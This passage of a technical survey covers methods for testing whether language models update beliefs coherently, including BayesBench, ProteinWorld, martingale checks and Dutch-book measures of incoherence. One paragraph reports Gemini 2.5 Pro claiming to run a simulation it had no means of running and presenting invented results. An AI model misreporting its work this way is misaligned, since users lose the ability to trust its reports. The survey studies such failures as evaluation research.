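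The models' own replies are a plausible cause, since each one stays in the transcript. In one case where readers blamed the writer, Llama 3B replied to an apology by telling the writer they had done nothing wrong, and that reply remained in the model's input for every later answer. But the active version also replaces the prepared facts with the simulated writer's messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replies.

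In a similar test, a simulated patient reported symptoms and the models assigned probabilities to four levels of urgency. Active conversation lowered the correct level's probability by 0.05 to 0.17 in five of the seven models, even when the patient described everything accurately. The two largest models showed no clear change.

### Letting the model work it out

The BayesBench models had to answer immediately with a single letter. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests newer models that can reason before answering. (The paper also tests sets of forecasts for coherence, within and across conversations.) Its environment, ProteinWorld, consists of invented proteins with invented properties, so a model can't have read about them. The prompt states how each property varies within each protein, what each experiment measures and how likely each protein is at the start. The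 model sees the results of up to six experiments and gives a probability for each protein.

In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of one property, which follows a normal distribution within each protein. If the mean is $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$, the likelihood of a result $y$ is

$$p(y \mid \text{protein}) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad \text{where } z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

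In one small example there are four proteins, equally likely at the start, and the experiment returns −1.47. Gemma 4 31B gave these answers:

| Protein | Mean | Variance | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Thalassogen | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Nebulase | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
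| Cryovitin | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The likelihood is about 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Because the priors are equal, the posterior for Xylocorein is $0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) \approx 0.967$. Without reasoning, the model identified the most likely protein and ruled out the right two, but it gave Nebulase more than ten times its correct probability.

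This was typical of the newer models without reasoning, while the older ones did little better than guessing. The errors also led to worse results when the models chose their own experiments. Filbry and colleagues compared them with a program that updated by Bayes' rule and chose its experiments accordingly. By the end, the program's credence in the right protein was on average over 30 percentage points higher than that of any of the five models without reasoning.

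With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior no matter how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or answers cut short when the model ran out of tokens. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

In the hard version, the properties depend on one another in ways that leave no exact formula for the likelihoods. A person would estimate them by simulation, drawing many random examples of each protein and checking how often they match the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method but had no means of running one. In one example it described running one anyway and reported invented results, giving a credence of 0.847 to a protein whose correct posterior was 0.261. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it ruled out two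 proteins whose correct posteriors were 0.162 and 0.261. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation, and all four of its credences were within 0.015 of the correct values. A program did that calculation, so the result doesn't show that the network can compute the posteriors by itself.

Filbry and colleagues also used 20 Questions, where nobody can write down the correct likelihoods for every animal and every question, so they took the likelihoods from the model. Suppose it gives the three recorded answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 if the target is a platypus, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 if it is an otter. The products are 0.36 and 0.09, so with equal priors and no other candidates the platypus should get 0.8 and the otter 0.2. The researchers compared figures like these with the model's direct judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers together. This tests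 only whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other, so a model with false beliefs about otters could still do well. Without reasoning, the models' direct judgements diverged from the calculated figures after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The external filter of Choudhury and colleagues greatly improved the play of models from 2024. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt the filter and compared it with a single prompt that asked the model to do the whole procedure in its reasoning. For three newer models, the prompt worked about as well as the filter, and sometimes better.

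### Whether a wrong answer means a lost belief

A model can fail a step check because it loses track of what it has accepted or because it makes a mistake in working out what follows. Xu and colleagues present one rule-discovery episode as an example of a model losing its belief state, but the model remembered the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The only rule left was "mountain or valley", which requires the middle number to be the highest or the lowest. The host had said no to the triple 9, −3, −6. In its reasoning, the model recalled this correctly and noticed that the triple was neither a mountain nor a valley. It then rejected the rule, even though the rule implied that the host would say no.

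Of BeliefTrack's three tests, only the isolation test controls for this, because it counts a failure only if the model answered correctly from the same evidence without the remarks. For the other two tests, a tester could put the same evidence in a fresh prompt. A model that fails there too probably can't solve the puzzle, regardless of how well it retains information from earlier turns.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on more capable models in *When Context Changes*. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and asked what was in a particular slot at the end. With the full log, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though another nine of Claude's replies hit the length limit. Given a summary of the final state, both answered all 40 correctly. The models could therefore read the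 final state but often couldn't reconstruct it from the log, and the test doesn't show whether they lost track of the state along the way or made an error somewhere in a very long calculation.

In a simpler task that requires no calculation, the text gives a variable one value after another and the model reports the latest. Qwen2.5-7B did this almost perfectly when there were no earlier values, even in long texts, but got worse as earlier values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the right variable.

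Guo and colleagues then used a probe to read Qwen's activations in a related test where users' preferences changed. When Qwen answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, out of 21 possibilities. With shuffled labels the figure was only a few percent, so Qwen's activations still encoded the current preference even when its answer didn't reflect it.

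Researchers trace the error of answering with an old value to attention, the operation by which a network weighs earlier positions in the text when it computes the next token. The current value may get more weight than any single old value but less than all the old values combined. For example, if the current value has a weight of 3 and each of eight old ones has a weight of 1, the current value gets only 3/11 of the total. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors in several families of models, without retraining. On the revealed-belief definition, an instance that answers with the old value accepts the old value, but a tester would be wrong to conclude that the network had lost the new one.

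Sometimes a model loses points for a mistake that has even less to do with its beliefs. In Bezerra and Yamazaki's tests, the weaker models lost many points because their answers didn't name the right piece of equipment. When they did name it, their credences were nearly as good as those of the stronger models, although this comparison leaves out the cases that were hardest for the weaker models to answer.

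### Conversations without an answer key

All these tests depend on someone deciding in advance what the evidence is worth. Bezerra and Yamazaki had to specify how far to trust each report, and chose this formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.5 + (\text{confidence} - 0.5) \times \text{reliability}$$

If a sensor reports a fault with confidence 0.9 but has a reliability of only 0.5, its report counts as 70% accurate. This rule is reasonable, but other reasonable rules would give different "correct" posteriors. Even with the rules fixed, an expert who worked through 35 cases without seeing the official answers disagreed with six of those answers. The researchers traced the disagreements to an unclear rule about ties and corrected it.

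Ordinary conversation seldom has such rules. Samanta and colleagues could not calculate a posterior for the Reddit disputes or the medical cases, so they used readers' votes and the urgency labels in a medical dataset instead. A label can show that a final judgement was wrong, but not how far any one message should have moved the model's credence.

BeliefTrack also fixes in advance which remarks count as noise. The hypotheses these remarks suggest are always wrong, so a model is always right to ignore them. Real users' remarks are not so consistently wrong, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback. The paper's checks of general ability would not reveal this problem, since they cover only mathematics and general knowledge. Without an answer key, a tester can still compare a model's new credences with its earlier ones, or its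 answers with one another.

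## Checking each update against the model's earlier beliefs

When nobody knows the correct posterior, a tester can still work out which posterior the model's own numbers imply. Suppose a model in the repair problem gives a credence of 0.30 to the switch being stuck open. The technician is about to press the switch and listen for a click. The model estimates that the chance of silence is 0.80 if the switch is stuck and 0.20 if it isn't. The overall chance of silence is then $0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.38$, and Bayes' rule gives the credence the model should have after either result:

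$$P(\text{stuck} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.632 \qquad P(\text{stuck} \mid \text{click}) = \frac{0.06}{0.62} \approx 0.097$$

The tester compares these figures with what the model reports once it knows the result, which requires no facts about switches.

The two posteriors average to the prior when weighted by the probabilities of silence and a click: $0.38 \times 0.632 + 0.62 \times 0.097 = 0.30$. If a model would report 0.80 after silence and 0.10 after a click, its average is $0.38 \times 0.80 + 0.62 \times 0.10 = 0.366$. By its own probabilities, its confidence will rise on average once someone presses the switch, so a report of 0.30 beforehand is unjustified. The averaging test is weaker than comparing each report with the corresponding posterior, because reports of 0.50 and 0.177 would also average 0.30 even though both move too little from the prior.

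A tester can see a person's response to only one of the two results, but branch queries can cover both for a language model. The tester tells the model in one copy of the conversation that the switch clicked, and in another that it didn't. Separate copies also stop one answer from influencing the next. This matters because *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that question order substantially changed the posteriors two models gave, even though both broadly followed Bayes' rule.

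### Bad priors and bad updates

A model can miss the correct posterior because its prior was wrong or because it updated by the wrong amount. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) traced most of the errors in their coin-flipping experiments to poor priors and found that the updates were broadly Bayesian. A model like that would fail a comparison with the correct posterior but pass a check against its own earlier beliefs.

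Results on medical records were much worse. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) randomly split each patient's measurements from a diabetes dataset into two groups. They asked the model for a diagnosis based on one group, then revealed the other in a second turn. They also elicited the likelihood of the new measurements with and without diabetes, and used these to calculate the posterior the model should have reached. The mean squared difference between that posterior and the model's actual posterior was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, a typical gap of about 0.24. For the other six models it was between 0.11 and 0.25, with the top of that range equivalent to a gap of 0.50.

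In six of the seven models, the reported posterior also predicted the true diagnosis less well than the prior, despite the extra information. The elicitation method probably explains part of this. The models had to answer with a single letter, T or F, and Pal and colleagues used the letter's probability as the credence, so a model may look more confident than it is for the same reason as in the BayesBench coin task. The researchers also asked the models to state probabilities, but the models often refused.

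The models also had no chance to reason. When Filbry and colleagues ran a similar self-check in 20 Questions, reasoning greatly improved consistency.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) turns the self-check into a single score that can be compared across models. The researchers measured how the probabilities of two rival continuations change when evidence comes before them. For example, the evidence is a speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers, and the rival continuations of "My favourite author is" are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare.

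For rivals $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule says that two quantities should be equal:

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}} \;=\; \underbrace{\log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}}$$

In the switch example, the rival hypotheses are "stuck" and "not stuck". The expected update after silence is $\log(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$. A model whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.80 has an observed update of about 2.23.

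The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many cases. Imran and colleagues used 6,460 cases in ten categories and read every probability from a separate instance. Scores ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher in almost every family, and across all models the score correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Even the best models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

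A correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also measured the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1 but was below 0.5 for all the models they tabulated. At the slope of 0.46 that they found for Llama 3.1 8B, silence would raise the credence in a stuck switch from 0.30 to only about 0.45. Imran and colleagues don't know why the slopes are so low, but suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being much less probable than the short answers.

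These models had only been pretrained, not trained further to be assistants, and none was much larger than 15 billion parameters, so the finding on scale may not extend to current assistants. The probabilities are also predictions of what a speaker will write next, so they are closer to beliefs about the speaker than to beliefs about authors.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applied the same coefficient to games where evidence arrives over many rounds. In early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Updating got worse as the games went on, so a good score on isolated updates gives little assurance that a model will update well late in a long conversation.

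### When breaking the rule gives better answers

Suppose half of all working switches of this type are actually silent. The correct credence after silence would then be $0.24/(0.24 + 0.35) \approx 0.41$. A model that puts the share of silent switches among working ones at 0.20 but reports a posterior of 0.45 is incoherent, because its own numbers imply 0.632. Yet the posterior it reports is far closer to the correct value than 0.632 is.

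In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact calculation from the model's own probabilities. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities are wrong in places, so exact calculation carries those errors into the answer.

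Chen and colleagues describe the information processing gap as the deviation from a Bayesian update. Filbry and colleagues explain that it compares a model's posterior over four fixed hypotheses with the product of the same model's prior and likelihoods. The gap is zero when the update is exactly Bayesian.

Pal and colleagues found the opposite pattern on diabetes. For every model but GPT-4o, the calculated posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the one the model reported. Both findings can be right, because a model may judge likelihoods well and conclusions badly in one domain and do the reverse in another. A large gap between the calculated and reported posteriors shows that some of the model's judgements disagree, but finding out which to correct requires comparing them with the facts.

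### Whether a model acts on its own beliefs

A model can make a bad recommendation because it has bad beliefs or because it fails to use good ones. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer how much the user cares about each. The benchmark is a program that applies Bayes' rule to the user's choices.

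Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B. One was trained on the flights users actually preferred, and the other on the program's recommendations, a method the paper calls Bayesian teaching. The program is sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds, but its recommendations reflect what the evidence so far supports.

The Bayes-trained model agreed with the program 84% of the time and the truth-trained model 69%, where guessing would give 33%. The Bayes-trained model has an advantage in this comparison because it learned to imitate the program, so the errors are more informative. When the Bayes-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The truth-trained model gave 48% and 26%. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either model, which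 is what we would expect if they are only accumulating evidence about a fixed taste.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes to estimate what each model believed about the user after four rounds, and calculated the best flight exactly from those estimates. Agreement with the program rose only from 84% to 86% for the Bayes-trained model, which was evidently already using its beliefs almost fully. It rose from 69% to 78% for the truth-trained model, which therefore held useful information that its recommendations didn't reflect.

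Edits to the models' activations support this reading. The researchers inserted activations typical of a user with a strong preference, such as for cheap flights, and checked whether each recommendation changed exactly when it should. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the truth-trained model scored 0.52, which is close to chance. Giving the truth-trained model the Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised its score only to 0.61, so better beliefs alone didn't make up the difference.

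The probes may make both models look better than they are, because the researchers trained the probes to reproduce the program's beliefs. But the probes recovered very little from the original Gemma model, so they weren't simply producing those beliefs on their own. Llama and Qwen models showed the same overall pattern, but all of this evidence comes from one task.

### The martingale property

The averaging rule in the switch example extends to any number of steps. If $c_t$ is the credence at turn $t$, the martingale property requires that

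$$\mathbb{E}[\,c_{t+k} \mid \text{everything up to turn } t\,] = c_t$$

for every possible history and every number of further turns $k$. The model may expect to change its mind, but it must not expect to change it in a particular direction. The average uses the model's own probabilities for what will happen next.

A language model's predictions can be tested for coherence using data the model makes up. A made-up coin flip contains no information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the model's prediction on average. For example, after three heads and one tail, the coin formula from BayesBench gives a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next flip. Suppose the model makes up that flip and then predicts the one after it. The formula gives a probability of heads of 5/7 if the made-up flip is heads and 4/7 if it is tails. The average, weighted by the probability of each made-up flip, is $\frac{2}{3}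 \times \frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3}$, the same as the original prediction.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could violate this requirement. The models' predictions passed the tests on short sequences that the models generated, but drifted on longer ones. The researchers called this effect "introspective hallucination", because a model's predictions change when its own output is added to its input. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

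The motivating example is a 100-patient trial of a headache drug, with results so far for 50 patients. The company asks a model to generate results for the other 50 many times, and uses the average to decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients carries no information, so the forecast for patient 51 should not depend on whether the model has already generated a result for patient 100. If it does, the order in which the model fills in the missing results could change the company's decision.

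Falck and colleagues concluded from their results that models do not use Bayesian inference to learn from examples in a prompt, a hypothesis that several theoretical papers had defended. Their experiments used simple artificial data, so they don't show how models behave on ordinary questions.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer an ordinary multiple-choice question repeatedly, one letter per line, with its earlier answers in view. At each step they measured the probability the model gave each option. Averaged over many runs, these probabilities shifted considerably during about the first five answers and then settled.

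The martingale property can fail even when the average probability across runs stays constant. Suppose that after ten answers, half of the runs give option A a probability of 0.2 and the other half give it 0.8. If every run at 0.2 then rises to 0.4 and every run at 0.8 falls to 0.6, the average stays at 0.5, but anyone who knew which group a run was in could predict its change. The property has to hold after each history, and averaging over histories can hide violations that cancel out. Kim and colleagues make the same point, and their main measure of drift compares near and distant predictions from the same history.

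They reduced the early drift in two ways. One was to put a few seed answers in the prompt, which they obtained by asking the model the question in the normal way several times. Five seed answers removed most of the drift. The other was to train the model to match its own later predictions, with this loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{k_1 < k_2}\Big[-\sum_a \bar{p}^{(k_2)}(a)\, \log p^{(k_1)}(a)\Big]$$

Here $p^{(k)}(a)$ is the model's average probability of giving answer $a$ at the $k$th step from now. The bar marks the later prediction as a fixed target, so training changes only the earlier one. In practice, the researchers looked at most six steps ahead. Training greatly reduced drift in both models they tested, and combining it with seed answers worked best.

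Kim and colleagues interpret the settled distribution as the model's true belief, which it can't express straight away. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama answered 78% correctly when asked normally, but its settled distribution without seed answers favoured the right option only 50% of the time. One seed answer raised this to 74% and five raised it to 78%. The repetition seems to have disturbed a reasonably good initial belief, which the seed answers then restored.

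A system can also satisfy the property without having any view of the question. A program that picked its first answer at random and repeated it forever would satisfy it exactly, since its expected future credences would match its initial ones. Some of the settling may come from the model imitating its earlier answers. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar feedback loop, in which the model uses its past answers to gauge how uncertain it is. Less drift also didn't reliably mean better calibration. On one set of science questions, the trained model with one seed answer had a calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the original model asked normally.

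### Predictable changes of mind

The martingale property also gives a test for models that reason at length or receive evidence from outside. If updates have no expected direction, the prior should not predict them. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to many cases:

$$\text{posterior} - \text{prior} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{prior} + \text{error}$$

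The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. It is positive if high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They took the prior from the start of a model's reasoning and the posterior from the end, using a second model to rate the confidence expressed in the text at each point. The questions concerned future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. Entrenchment was widespread across models and prompts. On questions with known answers, it was associated with less accurate forecasts.

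A positive score doesn't always mean that a model has updated badly. The martingale property concerns the updates the model expects, while the regression uses the updates that actually happened. Suppose 75% of the events that a model gives a probability of 0.60 come true, and 25% of the events that it gives 0.40. On average, good evidence will raise the 0.60 credences and lower the 0.40 ones. The slope will then be positive because the priors were too close to 0.50, even if the model updates perfectly on every piece of evidence.

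In another setting, models did the reverse. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined why background information did so little to help models choose experiments. It used the Martingale Score and excess movement, which compares how far credences move with how much uncertainty falls. In the standard version, movement is the squared change in credence, and the uncertainty of a credence $p$ is $p(1-p)$. For a coherent updater, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. In the switch example, both are 0.067. For the model that reports 0.80 and 0.10, movement is 0.120 but uncertainty falls by only 0.093, which indicates overreaction.

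The biochemical study also found that models overreacted to new data, updating more than a rational agent would, and the first batch of results replaced most of their prior beliefs. Some of this could be measurement error, since a prior measured too high by chance will appear to fall at the next measurement. The two studies are compatible, because He and colleagues mostly observed models arguing with themselves, while the biochemical study kept giving them real data. A model might defend its opinion in the first situation and abandon it too quickly in the second.

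### Separating consistency from skill

A model that is bad at a task may look inconsistent merely because it makes mistakes. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. The model can't choose wrongly, so the test measures only whether its belief stays consistent as the conversation continues.

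In an invented example, a circuit's main current reads zero, which either a dead battery or an open switch could explain. If the tester asks for one fault that fits the reading, either answer is correct. A model that leans towards the battery should still lean that way after the conversation adds a few steps of reasoning that favour neither fault. If its preference changes, lack of skill can't explain the change, because both answers are correct.

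Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics helped, but it also increased the number of logical failures, which the researchers counted separately. A model can therefore keep its belief steady and still reason badly from it. Imran and colleagues got a different result on size, but they also used a different test, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It depends on how well a model judges what one remark implies about another, a skill that also grows with scale.

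### When a model is right to drop its old likelihoods

The main objection to all these checks is that a coherent agent can revise its earlier estimates. Suppose the technician mentions, after the silence, that this type of switch hardly ever clicks. Silence is then about as likely whether or not the switch is stuck, so the model's probability that it is stuck should stay near 0.30. A tester who expected 0.632 would wrongly mark that answer as a failure.

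The tester can handle that case by eliciting the likelihoods given everything the model has been told, including the remark, which is itself evidence. Reflection is harder to handle. A model may be told nothing new but think for longer and realise that most switches of this kind are quiet. Conditionalization doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the agent has already worked out everything its beliefs imply. Real reasoners haven't, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that holding a model to its first estimates would often make its answers worse.

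A failed check is still useful because it shows where something changed. In the switch example, going from 0.30 to 0.80 multiplies the odds by about 9.3, but the likelihoods the model stated support a factor of only 4. The tester can ask for the likelihoods again in a branch query. If the model still gives 0.80 and 0.20, its current numbers are inconsistent, and a change of mind can't explain the result. If it now gives 0.84 and 0.09, the numbers fit, and the tester knows the model has revised its view of how switches behave.

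That revision needs a reason, such as a fact in the transcript or a step in the model's reasoning. A reason the model gives only when the tester asks is weaker evidence, because the model can choose likelihoods to fit an answer it has already given. A user insisting that the switch must be stuck would not be enough, unless the user had some way of knowing.

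## Checking a full set of answers together

A model's answers can contradict each other as a set even when every pair of them is consistent. Suppose a model in the repair problem accepts at turn two that the battery is dead or the switch is stuck, at turn five that the battery is not dead, and at turn nine that the switch is not stuck. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. A tester who compares answers only in pairs will miss the contradiction, so some checks have to cover the full set.

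### Satisfiability

Logicians call a set of statements satisfiable if there is some way of making each basic claim true or false under which every statement in the set is true. Write $A$ for "the battery is dead" and $B$ for "the switch is stuck". There are four possibilities:

| A | B | A or B | not A | not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | true |
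| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true |

For any two of the three columns on the right, some row has "true" in both. No row has "true" in all three, so the set is unsatisfiable.

Each additional basic claim doubles the number of rows, so thirty claims need about a billion. The constraint solvers that repair stored answers use much faster methods than checking every row, but the general problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every large case. This rarely matters for a set of a few dozen questions. Translating ordinary sentences into logic is usually harder, because it can be unclear whether two sentences conflict. For example, a switch that "works" might still stick now and then. Testers mostly avoid this translation by writing the questions themselves, so they know the logical relations in advance.

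*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) gives an example of an unsatisfiable set from Llama 2 7B. The model had to compare "A young girl rides her bike" with "This little girl is riding her bike". Its instructions were to answer "entailment" if the second sentence couldn't be false when the first was true, and "neutral" if it could be either true or false. The model correctly concluded that the second sentence couldn't be false but then answered "neutral", which contradicts that conclusion under the rule it was given.

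Asher and Bhar also argue that any model that spreads its probability over strings of text must make errors of this kind. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation can't sum to 1 if any other string has some probability. That is true of strings, but it doesn't follow that the model's credences are incoherent, because they can be measured in ways that leave out the other strings, such as the yes/no ratio.

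### De Finetti's theorem

A set of credences passes the bundle check if at least one probability distribution fits all the numbers. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that such a distribution exists exactly when the credences allow no Dutch book, which is a set of bets, at prices set by the credences, that guarantees the bettor a profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are.

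One of their bundles concerns the next day's return on a stock. They divide the return by the stock's recent standard deviation, call the result $z$, and split its possible values into four ranges. The table below shows three of the events they ask about, where 1 means the event happens in that outcome. The last column lists a model's credences.

| Event | z below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | Credence |
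|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z is between −1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| z is between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| z is between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

The first two events can't both happen, and the third happens whenever one of them does, so the first two credences should add up to the third. They add up to 0.7833.

A bettor can exploit the gap by buying one-third of a unit of each of the first two events and selling one-third of a unit of the third event. The purchases cost $(0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611$ and the sale brings in $0.8167/3 = 0.2722$, so the bettor gains 0.0111 wherever $z$ lands. If $z$ lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects one-third on one purchase and pays out one-third on the sale. Otherwise, nothing pays out.

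To find the best set of bets for a whole bundle, let $M_{ij}$ be the entry for event $i$ in outcome $j$, $p_i$ the model's credence and $b_i$ the stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. The largest guaranteed profit is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the limit on total stakes keeps that profit from growing without bound. The problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

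The profit also has a meaning that has nothing to do with betting. It equals

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_i \; \Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j - p_i\Big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes. In words, it is the smallest amount $d$ such that the model could become coherent without moving any credence by more than $d$. In the example, credences of 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 would be coherent, and each is 0.0111 from the original. For a statement and its negation, the profit is half the amount by which the two credences miss a total of 1.

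If a distribution fits the credences, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can make money in every outcome. This proves one half of de Finetti's theorem. The other half, that credences no distribution fits always allow a Dutch book, has a geometric proof. Each outcome is a point whose coordinates are the zeros and ones in its column, and the coherent forecasts fill the solid shape with those points as corners. If a forecast lies outside the shape, a flat surface can separate the two, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes for a Dutch book.

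*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that, because the theorem works in both directions, a profit of zero means no other test of the same numbers could show them to be incoherent. A zero doesn't rule out incoherence that would appear if the tester asked more questions. Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so a zero on three questions is weak evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent.

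### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 cases. A model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name, and estimated the probability of one event at a time, each in a fresh session. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

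Most of the study used GPT-OSS-120B. For this model, the average guaranteed profit was 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding to four decimals could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

The other fourteen models were all less coherent, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The worst, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, so in a typical case at least one of its 14 credences would have to move by about 0.20 to make the set coherent. Average profit varied almost a hundredfold across all the models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could affect their accuracy scores.

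The worked example above suggests that some of the incoherence comes from miscounting. To four decimals, the three credences equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the model had been given 60 past returns. It probably counted the days in each range and was off by two. If so, the mismatch doesn't reflect conflicting views about the stock.

Andrews and Sarkar then changed the prompt in various ways, all with GPT-OSS-120B:

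| Change | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Give the number of past returns in each range | lower |
| Tell the model to count them and then use its judgement | much higher |
| Name the company | slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | almost zero |
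| Mention that the user had coffee that morning | higher |
| Mention the user's gut feeling of "around 70%" | among the largest increases |

Supplying the counts helped, which is consistent with counting errors. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.

Irrelevant remarks raised incoherence up to tenfold. A small bias is enough to do this. Suppose the mention of 70% pulls every credence a tenth of the way towards 0.70. An event at 0.40 moves to 0.43, and its opposite moves from 0.60 to 0.61. The two add up to 1.04, and the guaranteed profit is 0.02, about ten times the model's usual average. The gut feeling might count as weak evidence about one event, but it can't be evidence for both an event and its opposite.

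Questions that link several events were harder too. When the researchers showed the model two stocks and added questions about both at once, such as whether each would fall by more than one standard deviation, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Part of that rise was inevitable because the bundle was bigger, so they also compared bundles that all had eight questions, four about a single stock and four about both. In the linked bundles, but not in the dispersed ones, the four joint questions together covered every way in which one of the single events could happen, so their credences had to add up to that event's credence. Profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked bundles, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days. This needn't mean that the model answered the linked questions any less carefully, since the same small errors will break more rules when more rules apply.

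The method also works on questions that don't have an answer yet. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, its average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times its average for the next day's return.

All of these prompt experiments used one model in one domain, and Andrews and Sarkar chose that model partly because it seemed unusually coherent. Other models may react differently to the same changes.

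### Checking one relation at a time

Most earlier work tested a single logical relation at a time. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted a way to find mistakes in models whose answers people can't grade. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although we can't tell which. GPT-4 failed some very simple checks of this kind. For example, it sometimes forecast that a sporting record would be worse in a later year, but a record can only improve or stay the same.

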